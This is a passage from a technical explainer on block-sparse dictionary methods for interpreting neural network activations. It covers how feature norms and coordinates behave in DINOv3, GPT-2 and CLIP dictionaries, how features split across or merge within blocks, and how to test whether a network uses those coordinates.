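0.59 cos Δ + 0.18 cos 2Δ + 0.12 cos 3Δ + …

For curves 30° apart, this is roughly 0.57 of its value at Δ = 0, while the first harmonic alone would give 0.87.

The norm can also carry a feature's content, as it does in a DINOv3 block for lighting. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D objects with the sun at many positions. One block's norm followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object at every height of the sun, and another block tracked cast shadows. A small norm in the first block may therefore mean dim light rather than weak evidence that the feature is present. Fel and colleagues searched the dictionary for blocks that varied with the lighting, so some agreement is expected. But both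 blocks responded on all twelve objects, so they don't depend on the shape of one object.

Another DINOv3 block responds to both cabbage and cauliflower. Images synthesized to match points along a path through the block change smoothly from leaves to florets.

Fel and colleagues then tried to use such coordinates to control SDXL, an image generator. They prompted it for a pretzel and held the pretzel block at a chosen value during four steps of generation. Different values produced different-looking pretzels. For blocks that represent hats, men and coffee, they fitted a Kohonen map to the values each block normally takes and generated one image for each point on the map's grid. Neighbouring regions of the grid produced similar images.

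The subject stayed the same while its appearance changed, which supports treating the coordinates as content. But Fel and colleagues present the results as pictures, without a measure of success. The values they chose could also differ in norm, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of direction.

### One feature in two blocks

The examples so far assume that each block represents one feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) found in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* that this assumption often fails. They trained ten dictionaries, which differed only in their random starting points, on artificial activations like those of Fel and colleagues. Each dictionary had 256 three-dimensional blocks and kept four active, one for each active feature.

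Some features split, almost always across two blocks. Different features split in different runs, and every feature fitted into one block in at least one run, so no shape was inherently too difficult. On average, the best-matching block recovered 77% of a feature's variance. Fel and colleagues reported higher figures on similar data, but theirs were for the best settings in a sweep.

The two blocks of a pair usually end up nearly perpendicular, so each holds some of the feature's directions. Suppose that each holds one axis of the centred weekday circle. Their norms are then

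|5 cos θ| and |5 sin θ|.

The two norms are 5 and 0 on Monday, 1.1 and 4.9 on Wednesday, and 4.5 and 2.2 on Thursday. Like the squared output of a single filter from a quadrature pair, neither norm is invariant.

The squares of the two norms still add up to 25, but a reader must know that the blocks belong together to use this, and the gate may drop the block with the smaller norm. If only the larger norm passes, one block is active on Monday, Thursday and Friday, and the other on the remaining four days. Someone who read the two norms separately would find two groups of days that have no basis in the week.

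Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. The two blocks in each pair began to specialize in the same feature at about the same time, and their subspaces became more similar before moving apart. They suspect that each block learns from the inputs on which it is active, which reinforces its differences from the other, but they say they do not fully understand the process. The two blocks would reconstruct the feature best together, yet they are active together only somewhat more often than chance.

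Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 did not prevent splitting, and allowing eight active blocks made every feature split. A different gate, which Jerpelea and Ananthram call Tournament Top-K, did help. It goes through the blocks in order of norm and skips any block that overlaps too much with one it has already accepted. Two blocks that share a feature must then each represent it alone, on different inputs, so both learn more of it. Once their overlap passes a higher threshold, the gate permanently favours the one that has won more often. On data in which some features tend to occur together, Tournament Top-K raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%.

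Splitting also occurs outside artificial data. In dictionaries for DINOv3 and CLIP, a model that relates images to text, Jerpelea and Ananthram found most features split among several blocks. They had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see the effect on a chosen feature. They describe these experiments only in outline, so it is unclear how much splitting affects the blocks that Fel and colleagues studied.

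### Several features in one block

Dictionaries can also make the opposite error. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three separate one-dimensional features in a single three-dimensional block. If two features have sizes a and b along perpendicular axes, the norm is √(a² + b²). It is 5 when (a, b) is (5, 0), (0, 5) or (3, 4), so we can't tell from the norm alone which feature is active or whether both are.

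A gate that limits the number of active blocks can encourage features to merge, because two features in the same block use only one of the allowed blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, so that simple features could have smaller blocks. This failed under all four selection rules they tested. Features settled into blocks of the wrong size early in training and stayed there.

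The coordinates can help to identify a merged block, because one can check whether they are reducible in Engels and colleagues' sense. The GPT-2 group for days, months, years and seasons is a harder case. One could call it a single feature for time with four regions, or four features in one block, and its norm does not distinguish between these descriptions.

Merging can also make two networks appear to share a feature when they don't. A crosscoder describes the activations of both networks with one shared code and gives each network its own decoder. When Jerpelea and Ananthram built a crosscoder from blocks, it often put a feature found only in one network into the same block as an unrelated feature found only in the other. The two decoders used different dimensions of the block, but the block's norm is large when either feature is present, so the norm alone makes the block look like a shared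 feature. Reserving some blocks for each network made such pairings much rarer.

### Reading a block by its norm and coordinates

Fel and colleagues use the norm to find where a concept is present, for example as a single-colour heat map over an image. They then collect the block's contributions across many inputs and find their principal components. The coordinates along these components describe how the concept varies. They display the first three coordinates as amounts of red, green and blue. In a block for rabbit faces, the nose and eyes appear in different colours.

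Using contributions instead of raw codes matters when a dictionary's decoder columns are not perpendicular, because the length of a code then depends on the basis chosen for the block. Subtracting the average contribution first also helps, though this step is missing from the formula Fel and colleagues give. For the circle of radius 3 at a height of 4, the mean square is 16 along the height and 4.5 along each axis of the circle, so without subtraction the first component is the height, which is the same for every day.

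Principal components can replace the arbitrary axes that training produces, but they are just as arbitrary when the points are evenly spaced on a circle, because the variance is the same in every direction. The same is true for the filters of an ideal energy unit. Even when the variances differ, the sign of each component is arbitrary.

A claim about a block should therefore remain true when the block's axes rotate. Claims about the distance between two contributions, the order of the days around a circle, and the variance in each harmonic meet this standard, but "the second coordinate encodes the day" does not. Dalili and Mahdavi concede that finding a subspace doesn't automatically provide interpretable coordinates within it, and that their own interpretations often relied on manual inspection.

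Plots also need careful interpretation, especially when the method for drawing them uses the expected answer. For the GPT-2 group that responds to dates, Dalili and Mahdavi fitted a projection that brings the 12 monthly averages as close as possible to evenly spaced points on a circle. With six coordinates and only 12 points, even random codes would explain about half of the variation in the target positions, so the plot is weak evidence that the group arranges months in a circle. The separate regions for days, months, years and seasons are better evidence, because the projection that revealed them did not use the categories.

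Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, argues for a stricter standard. If the step after a layer is linear, multiplying the layer's activations by any invertible matrix, not just a rotation, and the next layer's weights by its inverse leaves the predictions unchanged. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, such a change preserved every prediction but altered the cosine similarity between activations by 0.13 on average. Of the inputs that were among an activation's ten nearest neighbours before or after the change, an average of only 72% were among them both times.

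In the weekday table, the ellipse is the centred circle after a change that the next layer could undo exactly. The norm is constant on the circle but varies from day to day on the ellipse, so whether the days have equal norms depends on the coordinates in which the activations are found, and the network's predictions need not depend on it. The change preserves the dimension of the subspace, the order of the days around the ring and a linear classifier's ability to separate them. Cain's argument is less general for networks that rescale activations by their length before the next layer, as many language models do, because this rescaling rules out most such changes.

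Dooms and colleagues give another reason to trust subspaces more than individual directions. Their autoencoders had different restrictions and learned different dictionary entries, but recovered the same subspace of the activations.

None of this shows that the network uses the coordinates, since testing that requires changing them. One can take an activation for Monday, move the block's contribution to the position for Tuesday and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If the network uses the coordinates, its predictions should change to those for Tuesday. Moves of the same size in other directions serve as a control.

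On a centred circle, this test keeps the norm constant, so any change in the output comes from the angle. On an ellipse or an off-centre circle, following the observed points is better, because keeping the norm fixed could produce values that never occur in the network. Small steps can also test whether the positions between members mean anything. The experiment by Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim suggests that the positions between weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B are mostly meaningless.

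### When the norm is enough

The norm is enough to find any mention of a weekday if all seven days have similar norms and one block holds the whole feature. The first condition can be checked by comparing the norms of known mentions of each day. If the norms differ more between days than they usually vary for a single day, a threshold will miss some days more often than others.

The norm also works well for showing where in an image a concept occurs. Fel and colleagues found that, with 64 active blocks, maps of the norms of four-dimensional blocks were about five times smoother than maps of single directions. We would expect this if the coordinates vary across an object while the norm stays fairly steady.

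To detect a particular class of image, Fel and colleagues fitted a direction within each block instead of using the norm, and kept the block that detected the class best. Blocks did better than single directions at every sparsity tested, though the fitted direction gave the blocks an extra degree of freedom. The norm would be enough for this task only if the block responded to that class and nothing else.

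Some blocks lose little because they contain little information beyond their norm. If a block uses only one direction, its norm is the absolute value of one number and discards only the sign. That is harmless if the number is always positive, but not if positive and negative values mean different things. In the lighting block, the norm is the quantity of interest.

A zero norm is weaker evidence that a feature is absent than a large norm is that it is present, because another group may be carrying the feature. Dalili and Mahdavi checked for this in the ten word families in GPT-2. In 10.9% of the occurrences they scored, all of a family's main groups were inactive while another group supplied at least 40% of the signal for the family. The best single-direction dictionary had such gaps in 25.0% of occurrences.
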